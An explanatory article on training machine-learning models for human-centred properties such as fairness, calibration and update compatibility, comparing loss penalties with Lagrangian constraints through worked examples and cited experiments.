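# Training machine-learning models for human-centred properties with loss terms and constraints

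## What it means to train a model for the people who use it

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application or a patient's record, into a prediction. In supervised learning, the most common way to build one, developers collect past examples with the right answers (the labels) instead of writing the rule by hand. An optimisation procedure then trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels.

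The loss usually measures only error, but people who work with a model tend to want more from it. They may want to follow how it reaches a prediction, to know in advance which cases it will get wrong, or to keep the answers they rely on when it is updated. The people the predictions are about may want the model to work as well for them as for everyone else. Qualities like these, which matter because of how people use a model or how it affects them, are human-centred properties. Riedl, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, argues that they are needed partly because people's skill at predicting one another does not work on systems that solve problems differently from people.

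According to *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, there are no agreed guidelines for what "human-centered" means. The paper proposes a definition that covers everything from choosing the problem to refusing to build a system at all. Training can address only the parts of this definition that someone can express as a number.

### Loss, gradient descent and regularisation

For a yes-or-no prediction the standard loss is log loss, which Google's *Logistic regression*, a page of its machine-learning course, gives as

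$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $y_i$ is the label of example $i$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), and $p_i$ is the model's probability of a yes. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so the minus sign makes the loss positive and makes smaller values better. Suppose a model gives three borrowers repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the first two repay while the third defaults. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.105, 0.511 and 0.223, and the log loss is their average, 0.28. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the model had given the defaulter a 0.99 chance of repaying, the third term would have been 4.6.

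Accuracy itself makes a poor training target, because it changes only when some prediction crosses the line between yes and no. Nudge a weight slightly and accuracy usually stays where it was, which gives the optimiser no hint about direction. Log loss responds to every nudge. Gradient descent uses this: it computes the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to the weights $w$ and takes a small step downhill,

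$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and then repeats this many thousands of times. Log loss is thus already a surrogate, a smooth quantity that stands in for one with no useful gradient. Many human-centred properties need a surrogate for the same reason.

Low loss on the training examples does not guarantee good predictions on new ones. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay*, a chapter of an online textbook, illustrates the trouble with two thermometers that stand side by side and feed a linear model. Weights of (1, 1) and weights of (501, −499) both add up to 2, so the two models agree whenever the thermometers do. If the first thermometer reads a tenth of a degree high, the output of the first model moves by 0.1 and that of the second by about 50. Ordinary training may still settle on the second, because on a small sample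 its huge weights can happen to fit the noise a shade better. The remedy is regularisation, an extra term that counts against complicated or extreme models:

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, and $\lambda$ fixes how much it counts. It equals 2 for the first model and 500,002 for the second, so even a tiny $\lambda$ decides between them. In gradient descent the effect is to shrink every weight a little before each ordinary step:

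$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The same chapter tries this on an artificial problem with 200 inputs and only 300 training examples, where a model that ignored its inputs would have a squared-error loss of about 1.5 on new data. In runs with four software libraries, the loss ended between 1.08 and 1.80 without the extra term, and between 0.75 and 1.04 with $\lambda$ at one third. Stopping the runs without the term after two or three passes through the data would have worked almost as well, so the main benefit of the term was that it mostly removed the need to know when to stop.

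Regularisation of this kind is still meant to improve accuracy, but on new cases rather than the training data. The same form could serve other goals, since any quality that someone can express as a number computed from the model could replace $\lVert w\rVert^2$.

### Equal accuracy, different models

Many different models often fit the same data well, so adding such a term need not make the fit much worse. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film that shows four views of one murder. He did not claim to be the first to notice it, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025).

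*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on credit records from the scoring company FICO, where the task is to predict whether a borrower will default. Seven quite different types of model reached test accuracies between 0.70 and 0.74, each with a margin of roughly 0.02. The researchers then scrambled one input at a time and measured the new loss as a ratio of the original. A ratio of 1.18 means the loss rose by 18%, and 1.00 means scrambling the input made no difference.

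| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries, last 6 months | Burden of revolving debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine (RBF kernel) | 0.727 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 0.738 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Revolving debt affects the logistic regression's predictions more than the other two inputs do, but it has no effect on those of the additive model, which is slightly more accurate. A decision tree with seven leaves, small enough to print on a card, reached about 72% accuracy.

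Rudin and colleagues limit their argument mainly to tabular data with noisy outcomes, such as records of bail, health care and lending. Their conclusion that interpretability does not reduce accuracy in many such domains does not automatically apply to images or text. The existence of many equally accurate models seems to be a broader phenomenon. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) describes it as a general feature of modern machine learning that models with indistinguishable accuracy on held-out data process the data in substantially different ways. These models need not be of different types, since *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists changing the random seed and resampling the training set among the ordinary steps that can produce them.

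*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) makes "equally good" precise by fixing a reference model and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set is then every model of a given type whose test error is within $\epsilon$ of the reference model's. The right $\epsilon$ depends on the application, so deciding which models count as equally good always requires judgement. Models in the set can disagree on individual cases. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each 90% accurate may agree on every case, or they may disagree on as many as 20% of cases if they share no mistakes. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier work found that predictions vary most near decision boundaries and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

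In an invented example, two models sort 1,000 insurance claims into "pay" and "refuse", and each gets 900 right. Model A gets all 100 foreign-currency claims wrong, while model B's 100 errors are scattered at random. Both attach 90% confidence to every answer, so they have the same accuracy and log loss (0.33), and their confidence matches their results equally well. A clerk who has spotted the pattern in model A can check the foreign-currency claims by hand, accept the model's other 900 answers unread, and end with no errors. If the clerk checks any 100 claims from model B, they will find about 10 errors and miss about 90.

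Now suppose that nobody checks, and that most of the people who claim in a foreign currency are migrants. Model A then fails the same group every time, while model B spreads its errors evenly. The pattern in A's errors makes them both predictable and unfair, and log loss measures neither property.

### Which properties

Nushi, Amershi and colleagues, in *How to build effective human-AI interaction*, an undated piece of Microsoft guidance for engineers, suggest five measures to consider besides accuracy:

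- interpretability: how well a person can understand how the model makes a decision;
- fairness: whether the model performs comparably for different demographic groups, and allocates comparable resources to them;
- team utility: how well the person and the model perform together, and whether that beats either alone;
- performance explainability: whether a person can anticipate the model's mistakes;
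- complementarity: whether the model concentrates on the cases where people need help, instead of simply replacing them.

The list has no entry for model updates because changes over time are left to later instalments. One measure for updates is the compatibility score, which is the share of the questions the old model answered correctly that the new model also answers correctly.

Their practical advice starts from the situation of models A and B. When several candidates are about equally accurate, Nushi and colleagues recommend weighing performance explainability before deciding which to deploy, since their own study found that a team's results depend on how well people can anticipate the model's errors. They then express the hope that future work will build this selection into training itself, through augmented loss functions or constrained minimisation. They attach two warnings. Exact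 definitions of the five measures vary by domain and often provoke disagreement, and no metric replaces a study with actual people. ("Human-aware loss", a similar phrase, names a different idea: a family of objectives for tuning language models on human feedback, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derive from the psychology of gains and losses.)

### Four points of entry

A developer who has settled on a property and a way to measure it can bring it in at four points.

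A developer can choose among finished models without changing how they are trained. The developer trains many models for accuracy, drops the clearly less accurate ones, and keeps whichever does best on the desired property. For some simple types of model, algorithms can list the whole Rashomon set, which contains every model with close to the best accuracy. Rudin and colleagues show a set of 1,365 small decision trees for COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending. They point out that a simple loop over such a list will find every tree that satisfies a given fairness limit, even if the user thinks of the limit only after the list is made. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing the set is generally intractable. With neural networks, developers have to sample or search, and a sample of twenty networks trained only for accuracy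 may well include none that a person could follow.

A penalty puts the property into the loss. Writing $P(w)$ for a measure of how badly the model does on the property, training minimises

$$L(w) + \lambda P(w)$$

and every step of gradient descent now pushes towards the property as well as towards accuracy. The optimiser can therefore reach models that retraining for accuracy alone would be unlikely to turn up. In return the developer has to pick $\lambda$, and has to find a form of $P$ that responds to small changes in the weights.

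One common extra loss term comes from distillation, which trains one model to match another's output probabilities. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 146 errors on the test set. When they also trained it to match a larger network's probabilities, it made 74 errors, close to the larger network's 67. They wanted a model that needed less computation but was nearly as accurate. The same term can also keep a new model's outputs close to those of an old model that people already know.

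A constraint states a limit in place of a price:

$$\text{minimise } L(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(w) \le c$$

The limit $c$ might be a gap of two percentage points between the error rates of two groups, which is easier to debate than a value of $\lambda$. Training procedures often handle such limits with Lagrange multipliers, which are weights adjusted during training according to how far the model violates the limit. A constraint may be impossible to meet, which is useful to know, whereas training with a penalty always returns some model.

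Correction after training adjusts a model's outputs without changing its weights. The standard example is calibration, which means matching stated confidence to how often the model is right, so that of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the larger networks of their day were badly overconfident. They explained that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the log loss further only by raising its confidence. In one of their runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on test data got worse.

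Guo and colleagues recommend correcting a model's confidence with temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. For example, raw scores of 2 and 0 for two classes give 88% confidence in the first, and dividing them by 2 lowers that to 73%. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy does too, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. Temperature scaling therefore cannot turn model B into model A, because it changes the model's confidence but not which cases it gets wrong. A correction fitted on one set of data also may not hold on another. The 2021 paper cites evidence that calibration deteriorates along with accuracy when the data shift.

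Clinical studies usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which ignores calibration. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a patient who dies, above a random negative case, such as one who survives. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Halving every predicted risk leaves the AUROC unchanged, although a doctor relying on those risks would undertreat patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore recommends assessing ranking and calibration separately, as well as whether the model leads to better decisions.

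Many of these clinical experiments use the same records. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) released MIMIC-III to researchers in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. The database covers 38,597 adult patients and 49,785 hospital admissions involving intensive care between 2001 and 2012; 11.5% of the admissions ended in death. Its larger successor, MIMIC-IV, holds records of about 364,627 people, according to *M3*. Both databases come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, so a model that does well on either still needs to be tested on patients from elsewhere.

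## Choosing between a penalty and a constraint

A penalty and a constraint can use the same measure of a human-centred property and still produce different models. In the notation common in work on constrained training, $x$ stands for the model's weights, $f(x)$ for the loss, and $g(x)$ for a number that rises as the model does worse on the property. The penalised and constrained forms are then

$$\min_x\; f(x) + c\,g(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_x\; f(x)\;\;\text{subject to}\;\; g(x)\le\varepsilon$$

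where $c$ is now the fixed weight on the property and $\varepsilon$ is the limit.

Fixed penalties are popular in deep learning because they need only ordinary training code. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement must be met, for three reasons. A penalty may be unable to reach the solution the developer wants, finding a good coefficient can take many training runs, and a requirement expressed only as a weighted term in the loss is easy to relax without anyone noticing.

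### When the two forms agree

If $f$ and $g$ are both convex, then under mild conditions there is a penalty coefficient for which the constrained solution also minimises the penalised sum. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so any point where descent comes to rest is a lowest point. Some practical training problems are convex. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, proves this for the log loss of logistic regression.

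The loss $f(x)=(x-3)^2$ is lowest at $x=3$, but under the constraint $g(x)=x\le 1$, the best permitted value is $x=1$. Replacing the constraint with a penalty gives $(x-3)^2+cx$, which is lowest at $x=3-c/2$. A coefficient of $c=4$ therefore gives exactly $x=1$. With $c=3$, the minimum is at $x=1.5$, which breaks the limit. With $c=5$, it is at $x=0.5$, which is lower than the limit requires and raises the loss from 4 to 6.25.

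The value 4 is the Lagrange multiplier of this problem. Near the solution, loosening the limit by a small amount lowers the loss by about four times that amount. With a limit of 2, the right coefficient would be 2. A developer cannot work out the coefficient from the limit alone, because it also depends on how steep the loss is at the solution, which nobody knows before training.

### A limit that no coefficient reaches

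Neural networks do not have convex losses, and for them the right coefficient may not exist. Ramirez and colleagues show this with a problem in one variable, which they adapt from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova:

$$\min_{0\le x\le \pi/2}\cos x\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sin x\le\varepsilon$$

On this interval, the cosine falls and the sine rises as $x$ grows, so the best permitted $x$ is the largest, $x^*=\arcsin\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.5$, $x^*=\pi/6\approx0.52$ and the loss is about 0.87.

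The penalised objective is $\cos x+c\sin x$. Its second derivative, $-\cos x-c\sin x$, is negative inside the interval, so its minimum is at one of the two ends. The objective equals 1 at $x=0$ and $c$ at $x=\pi/2$. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the sine is 1 and the model breaks the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the sine is 0 but the loss is at its highest. At $c=1$ the two ends tie, so no coefficient puts the minimum at $\pi/6$.

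Knowing the true Lagrange multiplier does not help. For $\varepsilon=0.5$ it is 0.577, and with that coefficient the penalised objective is 1 at $x=0$, 0.577 at $x=\pi/2$, and at its maximum of 1.155 at $x=\pi/6$, the solution the developer wants.

The shape of the trade-off causes this. Plotting the loss against $g$ for every $x$ gives a quarter circle that bulges away from the corner where both are low. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line outwards from that corner until it touches the curve, and on this curve it always touches an end first. It is much harder to say whether the trade-off curves of trained networks often bulge this way near the limits people care about. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking would require knowing the curve around the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first.

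### Adjusting the weight during training

The Lagrangian approach keeps the weighted sum but lets the weight move. It rewrites the constrained problem as

$$\min_x\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; f(x)+\lambda\,\bigl(g(x)-\varepsilon\bigr)$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier, and then alternates between two updates:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda\,(g(x)-\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta_x\,\bigl(\nabla f(x)+\lambda\nabla g(x)\bigr)$$

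The multiplier usually starts at 0, so training begins as if there were no constraint. While $g(x)$ is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and each update of the weights pushes $g(x)$ harder towards the limit. When $g(x)$ is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and the constraint has less influence on the updates. Setting the step size $\eta_\lambda$ to zero freezes the multiplier, which turns the method back into a fixed penalty.

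The convex problem above, $(x-3)^2$ with a limit of 1, illustrates the updates. This example uses $\eta_\lambda = 0.5$ and $\eta_x = 0.25$, and starts at $x = 3$.

| Round | Multiplier | $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 3.48 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 4.06 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 4.05 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The multiplier slightly overshoots 4, a value nobody had to supply. This pushes $x$ just below 1, and the resulting slack in the constraint then brings the multiplier back down.

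The same updates fail on the cosine problem. The objective is still a hill in $x$ for every value of $\lambda$, so $x$ either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at an end. The remedy is to damp the updates. In the plain update, the multiplier is in effect a running total of past violations, so it is still high when $x$ has come back inside the limit. A proportional–integral (PI) controller, a method from control engineering, adds a term proportional to the current violation, so the multiplier drops as soon as the violation does.

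PI control is equivalent to the Augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a quadratic term, $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(g(x)-\varepsilon)^2$, to the objective. In the cosine problem with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the curvature at the solution is $-1.155$ without this term, and the term adds $0.75\kappa$. Any $\kappa$ above about 1.54 therefore changes the solution from a local maximum to a local minimum. With damped updates, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the correct $x$ at every limit they tried between 0.1 and 0.8. However, the method requires choosing an additional number, $\kappa$.

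### How much tuning it saves

To compare the two approaches on a trained model, Ramirez and colleagues used 400 points, half in class 0 and half in class 1. A linear model had to separate the classes while giving class 0 an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Since only half the points belong to class 0, this requirement conflicts with accuracy. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as penalty coefficients and then as step sizes for the multiplier. Six of the 20 show the pattern:

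| Value | Penalty: average probability of class 0 | Penalty: accuracy | Lagrangian: average probability of class 0 | Lagrangian: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49.96% | 99.75% | 59.56% | 96.25% |
| 0.1 | 50.17% | 99.75% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.24% | 99.50% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 74.98% | 74.00% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 4.6 | 88.89% | 50.25% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.50% | 50.00% | 70.00% | 84.25% |

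Fifteen of the 20 step sizes brought the model to the 70% target, with an accuracy of 84%. None of the 20 coefficients did, and the nearest one overshot to 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. The five smallest step sizes, one of them zero, missed the target because the multiplier grew too slowly for the model to reach it within the training budget.

This is good evidence that a step size is easier to choose than a coefficient, but a penalty might still reach 70% here. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 may well find a coefficient that works, and in the successful runs the multiplier settled at 1.83, within that range. The ten-point difference in accuracy is also between a model at 70% and one at 75%, and both accuracies were measured on the training data.

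A second test limited a small network for recognising handwritten digits to at most half of its connections. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of them in use, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. After five rounds of narrowing the range, a coefficient of 0.221 left 50.5%, which counted as a success because it was within one percentage point of the limit. The search took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can solve the problem in one, according to earlier work that Ramirez and colleagues cite. They also warn that removing more connections than the limit requires reduces performance, but in their test training accuracy was almost the same with a quarter of the connections (99.97%) as with half (99.99%).

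Each constrained run takes slightly longer than a penalised one. The median overhead over five runs was 5.2% for the classification task and 1.6% for the digit network (8.30 minutes against 8.17). For the digit network, seven penalised runs take about 57 minutes, compared with about eight minutes for one constrained run.

The argument that constraints improve accountability does not depend on these numbers. If a specification allows at most 2% of a model's answers to be unsafe, an auditor can check whether the model meets that limit, and raising it to 3% is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty's coefficient from 0.5 to 0.4 might have the same effect on the model, but it looks like routine tuning.

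Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit many problems. A preference often has no natural threshold, so a hard limit would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem has. A lightly tuned penalty is also often good enough. They exempt classical penalty methods from their criticism because these methods penalise only the amount by which a model exceeds its limit, which keeps the limit in the formula.

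Constrained training also has problems. Networks usually learn from mini-batches, which are small samples of the data, so estimates of the violation are noisy and make the multiplier fluctuate. On non-convex problems, training may oscillate or diverge. If the multiplier keeps growing, it is often because the model cannot meet the limit.

### Requirements that are counts or rates

The 70% test used an average predicted probability, which changes smoothly with the weights. People usually care about decisions, such as the share of applications a model approves, and these shares do not change smoothly. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, call limits on such shares rate constraints. A common example is a minimum recall, the share of true positive cases that the model finds. Many fairness rules are also rate constraints, as are limits on churn,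 the share of decisions that change when a new model replaces an old one.

Rates, like accuracy, have zero slope almost everywhere, so training usually uses a smooth surrogate instead. For a property that is harder to approximate, such as the size of a decision tree, the surrogate can be a second neural network that predicts it.

A surrogate can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a model must classify at least 70% of ten cases as positive, and the surrogate is the average predicted probability. If the model gives six cases 0.99 and four cases 0.3, the average is 0.71, so the surrogate meets the limit even though the model classifies only 60% of the cases as positive. If it gives all ten cases 0.55, it classifies every case as positive, but the surrogate is 0.55 and falls short of the limit.

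Another common surrogate is the hinge loss. For a case that should come out positive, it equals $\max(0,1-s)$, where $s$ is the model's raw score and a score of at least 0 means "yes". The total loss is never less than the number of errors, so a limit on the loss also limits the errors. But a case that passes with a score of 0.2 still adds 0.8 to the total, and one that fails with a score of −4 adds 5. Training may therefore reduce accuracy to satisfy the limit on the loss even when the model's actual errors are already within that limit.

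Cotter and colleagues observed that only one of the two Lagrangian updates needs a gradient of $g$. The update of the weights needs its slope, but the update of the multiplier needs only its value, and a program can find that by counting. Writing $\tilde g$ for the surrogate, their simpler method is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda\,(g(x)-\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta_x\,\bigl(\nabla f(x)+\lambda\nabla\tilde g(x)\bigr)$$

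Training updates the weights using the surrogate and the multiplier using the true rate. If the surrogate is too strict, the true rate moves well within the limit, so the multiplier falls and the constraint influences the weights less.

This version works without a guarantee. The proxy-Lagrangian method, which comes with a proof, also puts a weight on the loss. With the limits folded into each $g_i$, so that $g_i(x)\le 0$ means the model meets constraint $i$, the two objectives are

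$$\mathcal{L}_x=\lambda_0 f(x)+\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\,\tilde g_i(x),\qquad \mathcal{L}_\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\,g_i(x)$$

where $m$ is the number of constraints and the weights $\lambda_0,\dots,\lambda_m$ add up to 1. Training changes $x$ to lower the first objective and changes the $\lambda$s to raise the second. While the model breaks a constraint, weight moves from the loss to that constraint, and it moves back once the model meets them all. For non-convex problems the proof assumes an optimiser that can find nearly the best weights for any choice of $\lambda$s. Gradient descent on a neural network offers no such assurance, though Cotter and colleagues use it in practice.

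### Why the result can be a mixture of models

The guarantee applies to a mixture of models, and the cosine problem shows why. An optimiser that finds the exact best $x$ for each multiplier returns $\pi/2$ while $\lambda$ is below 1. This breaks the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, the optimiser returns 0, which leaves slack, so $\lambda$ falls. The process never settles on a single $x$, but the average over many rounds converges. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, a system that uses $\pi/2$ and 0 half the time each has an average sine of 0.5, which meets the limit. Its average cosine is also 0.5, well below the 0.87 of the best single $x$.

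For a classifier, this means storing several models and drawing one at random for each case. Training may produce a very large number of candidate models. Cotter and colleagues show how to reduce them to at most $m+1$, where $m$ is the number of constraints, by solving a linear programme for the probability of drawing each model. The resulting mixture does at least as well on the training data as the original one. The cosine problem has one constraint, so it needs two models.

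A mixture of models meets its limits only on average, so any one model may break them. Because the model is picked at random for each decision, two applicants with identical files could receive different answers. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that a randomised decision can feel less fair, and that mixtures take more memory and are harder to test and debug.

They therefore also tried keeping a single snapshot from training, the one that ranked best on both loss and worst violation. In their proxy-Lagrangian runs, this snapshot was never strictly worse than the mixture. Keeping the last snapshot was riskier. It had strictly worse test results than the best snapshot in four of seven experiments, and on one dataset the error and violations visibly oscillated during training.

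### Evidence on the surrogate methods

One of the seven experiments used a matching problem from Google, in which a small neural network predicts whether two descriptions refer to the same business. The researchers required a recall of at least 95% in each of the 16 most frequent countries, and separately for chain and non-chain businesses. They also limited the accuracy gap between chain and non-chain businesses. The violations below are for the most violated constraint, in percentage points.

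| Method | Training error | Worst training violation | Test error | Worst test violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 12.2% | 17.3 | 15.2% | 23.6 |
| Hinge for both updates, mixture | 24.1% | 0.0 | 25.4% | 2.8 |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, mixture | 17.5% | 0.0 | 19.8% | 9.0 |
| Simpler method, best snapshot | 18.9% | 0.3 | 20.5% | 7.5 |

Counting the true rate let the network meet the limits in training with a much lower error than the hinge did. On new data, the hinge model came closest to the limits but got a quarter of the pairs wrong. In six of the seven experiments, the simpler method's mixture had a lower training error than the hinge mixture, and its training violation was no larger in any of the seven. Cotter and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive on whether the approach gives better models on new data.

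A constraint does not always reduce accuracy. In another Google problem, deciding which search results to show, the researchers had about 71,000 training examples with unreliable labels and 1,814 that experts had labelled carefully. Training on the large set alone gave an error of 35.4% on its test data and about 36% on the expert examples. Training on the expert examples alone raised the error on the large set's test data to 39.3%. When the researchers trained on the large set and required an error of at most 33% on the expert examples, the simpler method's best snapshot met the limit and had a test error of 35.2%.

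How a limit is expressed also matters. If each group's false-positive rate may be at most 125% of the overall rate, training can loosen the limit by raising the overall rate. Cotter and colleagues report that limits on the difference between two rates tend to work better than limits on their ratio.

### When a limit holds in training and fails on new data

In the business-matching experiment, the proxy-Lagrangian mixture met every limit in training but broke one by 9 points on new data. This is overfitting to a constraint. The optimiser looks for weights that just satisfy the limit on the training examples, and they do so partly by chance.

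Constraints generalise less well from training data to new data when they cover small groups. In an experiment on income prediction, one constraint was computed from only 345 positive training examples and 179 positive test examples. The proxy-Lagrangian mixture cut the worst training violation from 8.0 to 1.8 points, but the test violation was 5.6 points with or without the constraints. Small groups also make it hard to check whether a model meets a constraint, because a model whose true recall is 95% can easily score anywhere from 92% to 98% on 179 cases.

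In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tune the multipliers on held-out data, as developers do with other settings. They fit the weights by gradient descent on the training set, but update the multipliers using violations measured on a separate validation set. The multipliers have less room to overfit the validation set than the weights have to overfit the training set, because a network may have millions of weights while a problem with three constraints has only a few multipliers.

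For one version of the method they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between validation violations and true violations is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(1/\epsilon)+\ln(m/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of validation examples, $m$ is the number of constraints and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance of the optimisation. The bound does not include the model's size, and quadrupling the number of validation examples halves it.

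The experiment used an artificial problem designed to encourage overfitting, with a required recall of 97%. The comparison method used the training and validation data together for both updates, so both methods used the same examples. Over ten random splits, using separate datasets consistently brought recall on new data closer to the required 97%. It also slightly reduced accuracy, as expected when the weights are trained on only half the data. The benefit was largest for a network with 100 hidden units and smallest for a linear model.

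Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, study when learning under constraints is possible. In the classical theory, a type of model is learnable if enough examples make it possible, with high probability, to find a model whose expected loss is close to the best achievable. Such a model can still break a constraint, so their definition also requires it to come close to meeting every constraint on the underlying population. They argue that models meeting both requirements are no harder to obtain, in the sense of their theory, than models in ordinary learning.

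These guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as the training data. If the population changes, a constraint can fail even if the developer enforced it carefully. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues advise developers to expect some overfitting and leave a safety margin. A team that needs a recall of 95% in use might train for 97%.

### Software and a language-model example

Developers do not have to write these updates themselves. Google released TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO), which grew out of the work on rate constraints. For PyTorch, *Cooper* (2025) presents an open-source library with several Lagrangian update schemes, designed for mini-batches and non-convex problems. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, who argue for constraints, helped develop the library and used it in their own tests.

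Ramirez and colleagues cite Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, as an example of training language models with Lagrangian methods and safety thresholds. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a model towards answers that people rate highly. Safe RLHF treats helpfulness and harm separately, and increases helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. A fixed penalty on harm would instead allow a few more unsafe answers whenever the gain in helpfulness was large enough, even though no one had stated how many were acceptable.

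A model can meet a limit on average harm and still give a few dangerous answers, because many very safe answers can offset them. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) extends the definition of learnability under constraints to pointwise constraints, which apply to individual inputs instead of an average.

### A decision procedure

The following order of questions draws mainly on the framework of Ramirez and colleagues, with the practical advice of Cotter and colleagues for rates.

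1. Is there a threshold that the model must not cross? If nobody can name one, use a penalty and report the level the model reaches.
2. Can the design of the model guarantee the property? Some requirements are simple enough to enforce directly. In one experiment, Cotter and colleagues imposed 148,800 constraints on pairs of weights, to make predictions rise or fall consistently with certain inputs, by correcting the weights after each mini-batch.
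3. Is the problem small? Classical solvers may then need far fewer steps than gradient descent. For convex problems there are mature libraries such as CVXPY.
4. For a large network, start with the Lagrangian updates and a multiplier of 0. If training oscillates, add damping. If the multiplier keeps climbing, check whether any model could meet the limit.
5. If the requirement is a count or a rate, use a surrogate to update the weights and the true count to update the multiplier.
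6. Train to a slightly stricter limit than the real one, save snapshots along the way, and choose among them by both loss and violation. Then measure the chosen model's violations on data that played no part in training or selection.

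## Updating a classifier without upsetting what its users have learned

A more accurate model can lead its users to make worse decisions. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a short version of *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge, so that she can enrol them in a costly support programme. The model is 95% accurate, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a new version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Because the doctor does not know this, she may now make wrong decisions about patients she used to get right.

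Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are elderly. The old model makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, but the doctor reviews every younger patient's case herself and always decides correctly. The new model makes only 20 errors, all on elderly patients. If the doctor still accepts the model's answers for elderly patients without checking them, she goes from no errors to 20.

### Compatible updates and the compatibility score

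Bansal and colleagues study a simple kind of teamwork. For each case, the classifier recommends an answer, and the person accepts or overrides it and then sees the result and its consequences. The person gradually forms a mental model, a set of beliefs about when the classifier is right or wrong.

Write $h_1$ for the old model, $h_2$ for the new one, $y$ for the right answer to case $x$, and $m(x)$ for the statement that the user trusts the model on $x$. An update is locally compatible with that user if, for every $x$,

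$$m(x)\ \text{and}\ h_1(x)=y\ \Rightarrow\ h_2(x)=y$$

In words, wherever the user trusted the old model and it was right, the new model is right too. A globally compatible update meets the stricter condition without $m(x)$:

$$h_1(x)=y\ \Rightarrow\ h_2(x)=y$$

Such an update suits every possible user, which helps a developer who cannot find out what each user believes. Few real updates meet the condition on every case, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes with the compatibility score:

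$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{number of cases both models get right}}{\text{number of cases the old model gets right}}$$

The score is 1 if the update adds no new errors.

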